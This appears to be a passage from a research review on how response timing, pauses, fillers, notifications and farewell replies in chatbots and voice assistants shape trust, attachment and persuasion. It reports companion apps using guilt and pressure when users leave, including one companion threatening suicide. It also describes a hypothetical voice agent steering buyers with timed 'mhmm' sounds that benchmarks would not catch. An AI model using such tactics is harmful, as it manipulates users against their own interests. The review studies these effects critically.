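The videos show what counselors do but not whether the silence helped. The evidence is weakest for the longest silences, since five of the six examples of holding space come from a single session. Another of the ten videos is titled "How NOT to Assess Client Preferences", which suggests it isn't meant as a model to copy.

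The chatbot calls GPT-4o twice for each message. In the first call, a prompt describes eight situations, which subdivide the five kinds, and the model picks one and sets the length of the silence in milliseconds. "I guess so" counts as vague and gets 2.5 to 3 seconds. "There's no point" counts as a rigid negative view and gets 5.5 to 6 seconds. "I'm so overwhelmed" gets 3.5 to 16 seconds. In the second call, the model writes the reply, following instructions for that situation.

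The software then releases the text with a short pause at each comma and a pause of 1 to 2 seconds at each ellipsis. While the text is paused, a status line shows a label such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly". If the user types nothing for a minute, the software sends a check-in such as "I'm still here if you want to continue."

Two researchers later sorted the messages in the trial's conversations by situation, and the model's choices matched theirs 86% of the time. This shows that the model can follow the scheme, but not that the pauses suited the people waiting through them. About 80% of the replies had a preset silence of three seconds or less, so the trial provides little evidence about long silences.

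### The trial

Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to the pausing chatbot and 25 to one that replied as soon as it could. All 50 had an East Asian cultural background, and the researchers warn that people elsewhere may interpret silence differently. Each participant role-played two conversations of at least ten minutes, one as a worker burned out after a year in the job and one as someone whose partner has grown distant.

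In the career conversation, the pausing chatbot scored higher on affective trust, the feeling that it cares (5.45 out of 7, against 4.73). It also scored higher on how well it seemed to listen (5.74 against 5.05). Cognitive trust, or confidence in the chatbot's competence, did not change detectably. In the relationship conversation, neither kind of trust changed significantly, and neither did perceived listening. In both conversations, people rated the pausing chatbot as more humanlike, smoother and more interactive.

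Somewhat surprisingly, pauses taken from counseling increased trust more in the less intimate conversation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that users value signs of deliberation more in career advice because it is partly practical. But they report no test of whether the effect differed between the two conversations, and with 25 people per group, a result could easily be significant in only one of them by chance.

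Six outcomes in two conversations make 12 tests, so correcting for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold to about .004. The p-value for affective trust (.024) is well above that. Only interactivity meets the threshold, and it was measured with a single question about whether the chatbot's "response pace was interactive".

Other scales have the same problem. Three of the six questions about listening mention pace or speed, as do three of the four about smoothness and one of the three about affective trust. People who noticed the pauses could score higher on these questions without trusting the chatbot any more. Affective trust rose by a total of about 2.2 points across its three questions. The pace question alone could account for that rise, since the groups differed by 2.8 points in how strongly they agreed that the chatbot paused intentionally. Human-likeness ratings are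 better evidence, because none of the questions behind them mention pace and they rose in both conversations.

### What else differed between the two chatbots

The instant chatbot had a two-line prompt asking for a supportive and reflective conversation, plus some formatting rules. The pausing chatbot had detailed instructions for each situation, such as to validate the user's feelings, gently question a rigid belief or ask how an experience felt. These counseling techniques could raise affective trust even without pauses. One participant credited both timing and content, saying the advice was more convincing because the chatbot "took longer to respond and corrected my behavior".

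The status labels also differed. The instant chatbot showed only "Thinking..." and "Answering...", whereas the other told users it was "in holding space". In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, supportive wording in a thinking panel raised warmth ratings, so these labels may have had their own effect.

Jiang and colleagues checked whether the two chatbots' replies differed in meaning. They used a model that converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists, and compared replies from the same chatbot and from different chatbots. In the career conversation, average similarity was 0.203 among the pausing chatbot's replies and 0.199 between the two chatbots' replies.

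This is weak reassurance, because such a measure mostly reflects topic and both chatbots were discussing burnout. Replies from the *same* chatbot also had little in common by this measure, so differences in subject could easily hide a consistent difference in supportive style. A list of five tips for burnout and a gentle question about burnout may count as similar, even though they feel quite different to the person receiving them.

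The prompts may also explain the largest result, which is that people took far more turns with the pausing chatbot. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the person using the pausing chatbot took more turns about 94% of the time. That chatbot's instructions called for very short replies in some situations, such as repeating the user's own phrase as a question or offering an unfinished "And because...". Such replies are quick to read and hard to leave unanswered. The one-minute check-in could also have added turns, and Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the instant chatbot had one.

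They also found more emotional words and first-person pronouns in messages to the pausing chatbot, and took this as deeper self-disclosure. They report p values of .04 for emotional words and .001 for pronouns, but their other statistics imply a sample of 47 rather than 50, and a two-sided test on those figures gives about .08 and .02. Both measures are totals, so if the researchers summed them over whole conversations, people who took more turns would score higher even if each message was no more personal. Messages were slightly longer with the pausing chatbot (19.9 words against 18.2), but the difference was not significant.

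Some participants clearly did find meaning in the silence, and one compared it to "a faint breath in conversation". Others found it irritating or suspected a malfunction, much like the people who waited 20 seconds in Tan's experiment. The trial is decent evidence that a chatbot with counseling instructions, pauses and reassuring labels seems more humanlike than one with a plain prompt, but it can't show how much the pauses contributed.

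Elbadawy and Kwon's *Beyond the Response* describes a cleaner study design for a student wellness chatbot. The study would vary a short delay separately from the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The paper gives no results.

### Always available

A companion chatbot answers at any hour, which no friend or therapist can match. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) explain why this might matter using attachment theory, which holds that people seek out someone dependable when they are distressed. A chatbot that always replies and never judges can serve as an unusually secure version of that person, which may appeal most to people who worry about rejection.

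Much of the evidence comes from users' accounts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. The posts describe comfort and a place to rehearse difficult conversations, but also emotional dependence, neglected schoolwork and companions taking the place of friends. Users who knew the companion was artificial could still feel guilt or grief.

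These accounts can't show how common such problems are. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, then had a language model prioritize quotations about dependence, distress and difficulty stopping. A language model also classified which posters were teenagers. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of its "teenager" labels were correct, but nobody verified the posters' ages.

Users also seldom describe a chatbot's availability apart from its other qualities. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analyzed 334 Reddit entries by people who considered themselves addicted to chatbots. One person had enjoyed having someone there around the clock who also complimented them endlessly. A curt companion might have appealed to them much less, even if it had been available all day.

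Claims of availability are easier to study because they appear in the text of replies. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee and colleagues gave four 2025 models 368 emotional prompts and classed replies with phrases like "I'm always here to listen" as reinforcing companionship. Replies that reinforced companionship were more common than ones that set boundaries. But every model was always available, whatever it said, so this kind of benchmark can't detect an effect of availability itself. That would require comparing a companion that is always available with one available only at set hours, which none of these studies did.

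### Check-ins and notifications

Companion apps also start conversations. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited five popular apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. The researchers stayed away from each app for 4 hours and for 25 hours, recorded any notifications, then reopened the app and sent a message.

All five apps used some form of "playing by appointment", a term from video games for designs that make players return on the game's schedule. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it for turning on notifications. The apps without a daily reward still nudged users to return, for example with expressions of worry about a user's absence or unprompted messages. Linky sent many unprompted messages, and it was often unclear whether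 a person or an AI character had written them.

The audit shows what the products do to a new user, but evidence of how users respond comes mainly from interviews. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom shared parts of their chat histories. While visiting her human boyfriend, one woman got notifications from her AI companion asking where she was and why she was with someone else, which she disliked. Another suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform "trying to nudge me into chatting", yet she had come to feel that the companion experienced time only through their conversations and might need her company.

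Both women were reacting to a message's timing and emotional content together. An operator could send a notification at 6 p.m. saying that a saved conversation is available, or one saying that the companion has been lonely since breakfast. The timing is the same, but only the second suggests that the user has hurt someone by being away. Operators could also use a notification to suggest a break, as some laws require.

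The two can also combine when a message refers to the time that has passed. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants reopened an app after several years, her companion told her it had missed her. The software had done nothing in the meantime, so only the wording gave the elapsed time emotional weight. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a method for detecting unhealthy patterns in AI conversations, includes remarks like this in its scoring guide as "guilt language", along with cliffhangers and invitations to return. An evaluator can spot them in a transcript without knowing how long the user was away.

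No experiment in this research sends people the same check-in at different times, or compares check-ins with none.

### When the user says goodbye

Researchers know much more about the messages chatbots send when users are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in between 12% and 23% of conversations across three datasets, and were more likely in longer conversations.

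They then had GPT-4o play the user on six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, pressure or another emotional tactic to keep the user there. The share ranged from 14% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used these tactics. Rauh and colleagues later told their five apps that they were going to unsubscribe, and most replied with sadness or asked them to justify the decision.

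De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six fixed replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Time stayed (action) | Further messages (action) | Would stop using the app (rating, 0–100) |
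|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 s | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 s | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 s | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 s | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 s | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 s | 0.93 | 70.0 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply. Promising one more thing worked best, though it added just 82 seconds, and it left people no more inclined to abandon the app than the neutral reply did. An operator thinking only of engagement would choose that tactic.

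The questionnaires suggest that people stayed out of curiosity about the chatbot's "one more thing" or anger at several of its other replies, not because they were enjoying themselves. They expressed that anger in short protests. In 75% of the conversations that continued, the person said again that they were leaving. Many people kept replying out of politeness. One, after the chatbot described grabbing their arm, offered to come back after eight that evening.

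De Freitas and colleagues call these tactics strategically timed, but their experiment varied only the wording of the reply, which always came just after the farewell. The promise of one more thing would probably make people ask what it was at any point in a conversation, but nobody tested it elsewhere. The participants also hadn't decided to leave. The study told them to say goodbye and added that they could keep chatting for as long as they wanted, so they may have been easier to keep in the chat than someone who had to go.

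### Warmth in the moment and attachment over time

Studying attachment requires following people beyond one session. Jiang's participants gave ratings right after short role-plays. De Freitas and colleagues measured time in minutes and did not check whether anyone came back the next day.

In another of their experiments, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, which suggests that farewell tactics don't depend on attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that tactics in which the companion acts distressed work better on more attached users, because they have more to lose. The result and the prediction are compatible, since ten extra minutes with a stranger creates little attachment and the promise appeals to curiosity rather than concern for the companion.

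The interviews do describe attachment. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to delete her companion after an exam, and its farewell made her second-guess the decision. Another told her companion she was leaving him, and he threatened suicide, which frightened her although she knew he wasn't real. What the companions said is enough to explain both reactions. The second companion was a user-made character based on a mentally ill character from a book, so the company may not have designed the threat as a retention tactic.

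Namvarpour and colleagues argue that a companion seems to reciprocate when it responds to what the user has just said, remembers what they said before and appears to have a self. The first two involve time, and losing them can hurt because users can experience an outage or a forgotten detail as a disruption in the relationship. Still, remembering depends on content as much as timing. One interview participant felt cared for when her companion suddenly brought up something she had mentioned long before, and a generic greeting at the same moment would hardly have had that effect.

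Rauh and colleagues cite one finding that measures something closer to attachment. Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that people feel more distress at separation from an AI that seeks a relationship with them. That finding concerns how the AI behaves toward the user, and Rauh and colleagues don't connect it with any schedule of messages. So there is almost no experimental evidence that timing alone creates attachment. The evidence that it creates momentary warmth is slightly stronger, but in the one trial designed around supportive pauses, the wording also changed.

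### Is a companion like a slot machine?

Critics often compare engaging technology to gambling. An animal that got food unpredictably for pressing a lever keeps pressing much longer after the food stops than one that got food for every press. Slot machines also pay out unpredictably, and critics worry that chatbots reward their users in the same way.

The slot machine comparison fits the timing of chatbot replies poorly, because a chatbot answers every message, usually within seconds. A person who takes an hour to text back one day and a minute the next is much more like a slot machine. Jiang's chatbot replied after delays of varying length, but it always replied.

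The accounts that Shen and colleagues collected don't fit the comparison very well either. Their central finding is that users get exactly what they want with almost no effort, which they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. This is closer to the lever that always gives food. In the largest group, with 125 entries, people were absorbed in role-playing stories and mentioned design features including customization and the ability to run several chats at once. In the next largest, with 86 entries, people had become attached to a companion, and agreeableness seemed to play a central part.

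Unpredictability may still play some part through the content of replies. The same prompt can produce a different reply each time, and earlier theoretical work that Shen and colleagues cite lists this, along with notifications, among the potentially addictive features of chatbots. Some of the users they studied couldn't resist trying one more idea for a story, perhaps because they didn't know how it would turn out. Self-reports are also a poor way to detect the effect of a reward schedule, since even gamblers are unlikely to mention one. Critics of the idea of chatbot addiction argue that there is too little evidence of real impairment. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 63 described conflict with other parts of life, but people who post about addiction are not typical users.

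Unprompted messages are a better candidate for irregular reward, because users can't predict when one will come. Researchers could test this by sending some users check-ins at fixed times and others the same number at random times, then stopping both and seeing who keeps opening the app. None of these studies ran such a test. The clearest case of irregular reward in a companion app is Linky's games, which are separate from how the companion talks. They include slot-machine games and others in which users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity.

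## Gaps, fillers and interruptions in spoken conversation

In typed chat, sending a message shows that the user has finished. A voice system gets no such signal, so it has to judge at each silence whether the person has finished speaking or is only thinking. If it guesses wrong, it either interrupts the person or leaves an awkward gap.

### How a voice system decides when to speak

The original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write a reply, and a third model to read it aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, was faster because a single model processed and produced speech. Both systems took turns with the user and needed a turn detector, a small separate model that decides when the user has finished. As Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, the system cuts the user off if the detector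 ends the turn too soon, and the reply feels sluggish if it ends the turn too late.

The simplest way to detect the end of a user's turn is to wait for a set amount of silence. With a limit of 0.7 seconds, every reply would start at least 0.7 seconds after the user stopped, and the system would interrupt anyone who paused for 0.8 seconds to find a word. A shorter limit speeds up replies but causes more interruptions. More advanced detectors still make mistakes. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems, and the strongest detected 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 0.37 seconds.

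A full-duplex system listens and speaks at the same time. GPT-Live, which has powered ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The model described in Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* alternates between taking in 0.2 seconds of sound and generating 0.2 seconds of its own. Such a model receives silence as part of its input, so it can learn what different silences mean without a separate detector.

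This also lets the system give backchannels, the short acknowledgments such as "mhmm" that listeners make without taking over the conversation. The system can stop talking when the user interrupts, but carry on if the user only says "yeah". GPT-Live can also keep chatting while a stronger, slower model works on a hard question, though Uberti and Malkani warn that this chat can hide only so much delay.

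Better timing can help the user. OpenAI reports in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) that a language tutor from the company Speak interrupted learners almost 80% less with GPT-Live than with turn-based systems. The learners got more time to think of the word they wanted.

### How long current systems take

In 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines published measurements of how long its own model and several rival models took to start speaking after the user's turn on a standard set of recordings.

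| Model | Reasoning setting | Response delay |
|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small (Thinking Machines) | None | 0.40 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Google) | Minimal | 0.57 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Google) | High | 0.94 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (OpenAI) | Minimal | 1.18 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (OpenAI) | Extra high | 1.63 s |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus Realtime (Alibaba) | None | 2.14 s |

Even the fastest system in the table takes about twice as long as the usual human gap. The table predates GPT-Live, whose speed Uberti and Malkani describe only as "sub-second responsiveness". OpenAI opened a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers on November 19, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026).

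Published delay figures can also leave out part of the wait. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a turn detector that takes the user's intent into account. It reports an average delay of 0.16 seconds for the model alone and 0.63 seconds for the whole system, which is closer to what a user would experience.

Some of the delay comes from reasoning that improves the answers. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to produce audio with minimal reasoning and 2.33 seconds with high reasoning. Its score on a test of spoken reasoning questions rose from 71.8% to 96.6%.

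### Waiting for a virtual person

Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, tested longer waits. Their 54 participants, recruited at a university, wore virtual reality headsets and talked to nine animated characters while running errands. They returned a shirt to a store, checked into a hotel and asked museum staff about history. A language model wrote the characters' replies in real time.

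The characters started to answer after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, some stood still and looked at the participant. Others had a rotating icon above their heads and made a processing sound. The rest used what the researchers call a natural filler, touching their chin or the back of their head and saying something like "Hmm, let's see..." Every participant met all nine combinations of delay and filler, and rated each character right after talking to it.

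When there was no filler, participants rated characters that took 6.5 seconds to reply worse on every measure than those that took 1.5 seconds. They felt less engaged and more uncomfortable, formed a worse impression, thought the character less competent and were less willing to interact with it again. Across all the characters, after allowing for the other factors, delay explained about 42% of the variation in how quick they seemed, but only 7% for perceived competence and for willingness to interact again, and 2% for discomfort.

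Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above 4 seconds make the experience significantly worse. But they tested nothing between 4 and 6.5 seconds, so they can't say at what delay the experience starts to get worse. Between 1.5 and 4 seconds, the only reliable difference was in how quick the character seemed. They also write that delays affect trust, but they didn't ask participants about trust directly. The closest they came was one question on whether the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive".

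With delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds, the natural filler made characters seem quicker to respond, even though the question asked how soon they began to respond "meaningfully" and the real answer came no sooner. The filler had no reliable effect on the other ratings at any given delay, and the icon and sound had no reliable effect on any rating. Yet when participants later watched a video of the three options, 35 of the 54 ranked the natural filler first, ahead of the icon and sound and of no filler.

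Participants pressed a button to mark the end of their turn, which removed the usual doubt about whether the system had detected it. In an ordinary voice call, a 6.5-second silence might seem even worse, because the user could also wonder whether the system had picked up anything they said.

### Why the delay hurt here but helped in some text studies

In Tan's text experiment, longer waits made answers seem more thoughtful. The medium could explain much of the difference, since a two-second gap is already long in speech. A person waiting for text can also look away or reread the question, whereas these participants faced a character looking back at them. When explaining their choice of least favorite character, 20 of the 54 complained that it didn't move during the wait.

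The tasks may also matter, since returning a shirt doesn't seem to call for much thought, but they probably don't explain everything. Booking a hotel room is just as routine, yet a 5-second wait did almost no harm to the text chatbot in Kim's videos. That suggests people are less patient in speech, though the two experiments are too different to establish it.

Tan's participants experienced one delay throughout, while Maslych's met both quick and slow characters within about half an hour, so the slow ones may have seemed worse by comparison. The two studies also measured different things, and Maslych and colleagues didn't measure thoughtfulness. A character that takes 6.5 seconds to reply could seem more thoughtful and still be tiresome to talk to.

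The virtual reality experiment can't show whether a short pause is better than none, because its software took at least 1.5 seconds to respond. The text studies in which a delay made a chatbot seem more humanlike or present usually compared the delayed reply with a nearly instant one. A voice that answers within a few milliseconds might also seem unnatural. Testing these explanations would require using the same delays and tasks in speech and text.

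### Saying "uh" and "um"

People often say "uh" or "um" when they hesitate. The sound may also signal to the listener that the speaker isn't done. *What makes a good pause?* (2023) calls this a turn-holding cue, but notes that recordings of ordinary speech are weak evidence for it, because whatever made the speaker hesitate could also explain what happened next.

A voice system can use fillers to keep its turn while it works. "Hmm" only suggests thought, but "let me check your record" is a factual claim, which is false if the software isn't checking anything.

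In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had people in Ireland play an online game with a synthetic voice. The players and the voice took turns describing a picture for the other to pick out. The voice spoke fluently to 30 players and began with "uh" or "um" for 26. Players rated the fluent voice as less competent and dependable as the game went on, but their ratings of the hesitant voice held steady.

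Jacka and colleagues summarize this as the hesitant voice seeming more competent. More exactly, hesitation prevented a decline in perceived competence, and it isn't clear why ratings fell without it. Perhaps players took the hesitation as a sign that the voice was working out what to say. They didn't rate the hesitant voice as more humanlike, which counts against the idea that hesitation works by making a machine seem like a person.

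The researchers also measured players' behavior by recording how they described pictures, for example whether they said "the small bone" when a larger one was in view. The voice's hesitation had no clear effect on these descriptions.

Other research suggests that hesitation has drawbacks. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) describes an experiment in which synthetic speech sounded most confident without fillers and least confident with a filler in the middle of a sentence. Maslych and colleagues cite a study in which simple fillers made a robot seem less intelligent and likable, and others in which more elaborate fillers, such as "let me think" with a gesture, did not. These results can all be right, since a voice can sound unsure and still seem competent, and the position of the filler may matter. They don't support a general rule that an "um" makes a voice more credible.

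Maslych and colleagues suggest that assistants use neutral signals, or none, when accuracy matters more than being liked, because they worry that people may forgive a humanlike assistant's errors and stop checking its answers. This is a reasonable precaution for medical advice, but their experiment didn't test it.

### Speed, pauses and decisions

Operators can directly control how a voice speaks. Developers can set GPT-Live-1's pace in written instructions. In older systems, they can mark up the text to slow down a phrase or insert a pause. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), an experiment on decisions from forecasts, used such markup to set off phrases like "could potentially" so that listeners would notice the doubt. These pauses drew attention to real uncertainty in the forecasts. But the experiment compared speech with text and charts, so it didn't test the effect of the pauses themselves.

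*Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) cites research on human speech by Apple and colleagues (1979) that links fast speech to both persuasiveness and irritability. It adds that slow speech may come across as considerate, and that listeners find fast speech harder to process. If so, fast speech might persuade partly by leaving listeners less time to find flaws in an argument. The 1979 research is a reason to test this with current voice models, but it doesn't establish what the result would be, and none of the experiments described here repeats it with such a model.

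*Does speech rate influence intertemporal decisions?* measured decisions instead of impressions. People in a laboratory heard recordings, read either slowly or quickly, that stated the payoffs of options paid at different times. Speed had no overall effect on what they chose. It had a small effect among women and none among men, but an effect that appears in only one subgroup is weak evidence. The researchers also kept the two speeds close together so that both would sound natural, which makes the result a poor guide to the effect of a noticeably fast voice.

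*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) found much larger effects with synthetic Mandarin voices. In a question-answering task, an authoritative manner of speaking raised the rate at which listeners made the intended choice from 22.7% to 77.3%. Exaggerating the manner further made little difference (76.4%). In a shopping task, an emotional manner raised intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76. This is good evidence that how a synthetic voice speaks can change choices. But an authoritative manner can involve pitch and emphasis as well as timing, so the results don't show that pauses or speed caused the effect.

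Research on purchases has the same limitation. *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024) studies product recommendations, but it varies the voice's perceived tone, age and gender, not its timing. So we still don't know how a well-placed pause affects what people buy or whose advice they follow.

OpenAI says that GPT-Live's "mhmm" lets users know it is following along, but a person describing a plan to quit their job could also hear it as approval. An experiment could vary such acknowledgments while people talk through a decision and then record what they decide, but none of these studies does so.

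### What turn-taking benchmarks measure

Developers test conversational timing with benchmarks such as Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays recorded or synthetic speech to a model and scores its reaction. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes the first version, which mainly measures the share of clips in which the model takes the turn. That share should be low when the speaker merely pauses and high when the speaker has finished or interrupts. The benchmark also times the response.

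Version 1.5 tests how a model responds when someone else talks while it is speaking. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) explains that the model should stop and respond if the user interrupts, but carry on if the user only says "mhmm". Other clips contain background speech or a third person talking to the user. Thinking Machines reports an average score of 77.8 for its own model, against 54.3 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 46.8 for GPT-Realtime-2, both with minimal reasoning.

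Benchmarks usually judge the model's own acknowledgments by how closely they resemble people's. *Context Spanning* (2026) describes a score for how far their timing departs from that of human listeners. *FLEXI* (2025) uses GPT-4o to mark where acknowledgments should go, so its standard is a language model's opinion. *TurnBench* criticizes benchmarks for defining interruptions and acknowledgments differently from one another, which makes scores hard to compare.

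These tests are useful for judging whether a system is pleasant and practical to talk to. They can't detect undue influence because they use a recording in place of a live user, so they can't measure changes in a listener's trust, opinions or purchases. Humanlike timing doesn't rule out undue influence, since skilled salespeople also have it.

An insurance company's voice agent could earn an excellent score on the benchmarks if it answers within half a second, stops when interrupted and ignores stray noises. The same agent could murmur "mhmm" whenever a customer leans toward buying and fall silent whenever the customer objects. The benchmarks wouldn't detect this, because nobody is selling anything in their clips. They can detect some crude forms of pressure, since an agent that kept talking over the customer would score badly.

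OpenAI also had people compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode in conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, and they strongly preferred GPT-Live. They judged how well the conversation flowed and how natural it felt, not whether it had changed their minds.

OpenAI's safety tests bear more directly on influence. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) includes a test of emotional reliance, on which GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor 0.88, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Testers also tried to elicit scams and manipulation from the model. But the card describes no test that varies when the model speaks, pauses or says "mhmm". OpenAI plans to monitor users' emotional reliance over the longer term. This could reveal a growing attachment to the voice, but wouldn't by itself show whether timing was the cause.

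## How to measure the effect of delivery with the words held fixed

Jiang and colleagues gave their pausing chatbot different instructions from the instant one, and Gressel and colleagues gave their texting agent a persona and a memory as well as delays. When the words and the timing change together, their effects are very hard to separate. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating each reply once, storing it, and randomizing only how it is delivered.

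### One stored reply

To test whether a nine-second wait makes career advice more persuasive than a two-second wait, a researcher would have a model write the advice and save the text before software assigns each participant to one of the two waits. Because everyone reads the same words, any difference in what the two groups do next comes from the wait or from chance. If the model wrote the advice after the assignment, its input might differ between the groups, for example by a line in the prompt, and the advice might then differ too.

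Storing the reply also makes the timing more exact. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o write its answers live, and had to exclude participants whose waits ran too long. They set their shortest wait at 2 seconds because models rarely started replying in under a second. A stored reply can load in the participant's browser before the wait begins, and a timer there can show it after any delay, even one close to zero.

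An experiment needs more than one stored text, because a single text might happen to suit one kind of delivery. Zhou and colleagues used ten passages, five for each kind of writing, and matched them at random with five display styles, so each passage appeared in every style across the sample. They also checked that passages of the same kind were about equally hard to read. But ten passages are a small sample of what a chatbot might write, and recruiting more readers doesn't make that sample larger. A researcher with a large budget might do better with fifty texts and fewer readers for each.

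The stored reply has to fit the question, so this design works best when the researcher chooses the question. The compar:IA site could replay stored answers to ordinary visitors only because many of them typed the same prompts.

Delivery can also change who supplies an outcome. If a long wait drives away impatient people, those who stay to rate the answer may be more forgiving. The safest remedy is to use an outcome that exists for everyone, such as whether each person assigned to the wait took the job. When some outcomes are missing, a researcher can calculate how much they could change the result. A replay on compar:IA might have changed which visitors voted, so Chen and colleagues calculated the largest and smallest penalties consistent with such a change. Even the smallest was well above zero.

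### Crossing the text with the delivery

An operator who wants to persuade people will usually change the words too. A 2 × 2 experiment tests both. It needs two stored texts, one neutral and one persuasive, and two ways of showing them. Plain delivery might stream the text at once, while humanized delivery might add typing dots and a delay at typing speed. Chance assigns each person to one of the four combinations, and the letters stand for the average outcome in each:

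| | Plain delivery | Humanized delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | A | B |
| Persuasive text | C | D |

Three differences between these averages answer three questions:

content effect = [(C − A) + (D − B)] ÷ 2

delivery effect = [(B − A) + (D − C)] ÷ 2

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

The content effect is how much the persuasive text adds, averaged over both kinds of delivery. The delivery effect is how much humanized delivery adds, averaged over both texts. The interaction is how much more humanized delivery adds to the persuasive text than to the neutral one.

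Here is an invented example. A bank's chatbot mentions a savings account, and these shares of people start an application:

| Invented figures | Plain delivery | Humanized delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 20% | 20% |
| Persuasive text | 30% | 38% |

The content effect is (10 + 18) ÷ 2 = 14 percentage points. The delivery effect is (0 + 8) ÷ 2 = 4 points, and the interaction is 8 − 0 = 8 points. Humanized delivery added 8 points with the persuasive text and none with the neutral text, so the 4-point average isn't accurate for either. A researcher who tested only the neutral text would conclude that delivery doesn't matter.

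Real studies could make the same mistake. Tan's participants asked an assistant for help with slogans and emails, and it wasn't selling them anything. Finding no effect on trust in that setting is only weak evidence about a sales chatbot.

The two texts should be about the same length, because a delay based on typing speed would hold back the longer one for longer. They should also make the same request and give the same facts about it, unless the facts are what the researcher means by persuasion. "Humanized delivery" combines typing dots with a delay, so if it works, researchers need another experiment to separate their effects.

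Some large studies have already tested the effect of content, which is half of this design. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who learned about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to argue for one side and, in one version, to use manipulative tactics. A comparison group read one-sided arguments on cards. Afterwards participants could act on their view, for example by giving up part of a bonus to support a cause or to try the supplement.

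Those outcomes are much better than ratings. The causes and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know that when they decided. However, the chat and the cards differ in wording, back-and-forth and delivery, so we can't tell from the study how much delivery contributed. Adding a delivery factor might not take much work. According to *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), the platform behind the study has a words-per-minute setting that delays a model's messages to mimic human typing. Akbulut and colleagues don't give the setting in their main text.

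### What changes after the first reply

Stored replies work well for one exchange. In a longer conversation, delivery can change what the user writes, as it did for a few of Tan's participants when the waits were long. The model then responds to different messages, so from the second reply onwards the fast and slow groups no longer read the same words.

A comparison at the end of such a conversation is still fair, and it measures the overall effect of slowing a chatbot down, which is useful for operators to know. It doesn't show the effect of the slowness when the words stay the same, but researchers have several ways to get closer to that.

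**Fixed scripts** give everyone the same replies whatever they write. This works when people answer by pressing buttons, but in free conversation a scripted reply soon fails to address something the user has said. As a compromise, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) planted manipulative moves at set points in live AI chats, in which 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation. Each move was tied to a decision that the participant had to make. The model still generated the exact wording, and human coders found that the conversations matched the plan substantially but not perfectly. A delivery experiment could be stricter by storing the crucial recommendation word for word and leaving the rest of the chat live.

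**Keeping the model unaware of the delivery condition** prevents it from adapting its text to the timing, as it could have done in Jones and Bergen's Turing test and in Jiang's trial. It is better for separate software to set the timing after the model has finished writing. That software also has to hide message times from the model. Deliberate Lab, for example, includes the time of each message in the chat history it gives its models, so a model could detect that its replies were slow and apologize. In the platform's group chats, the typing-speed setting also helps determine which of several models sends the next message, so changing the speed would change the content. Even a model without timing information will respond to users who write differently because of the timing.

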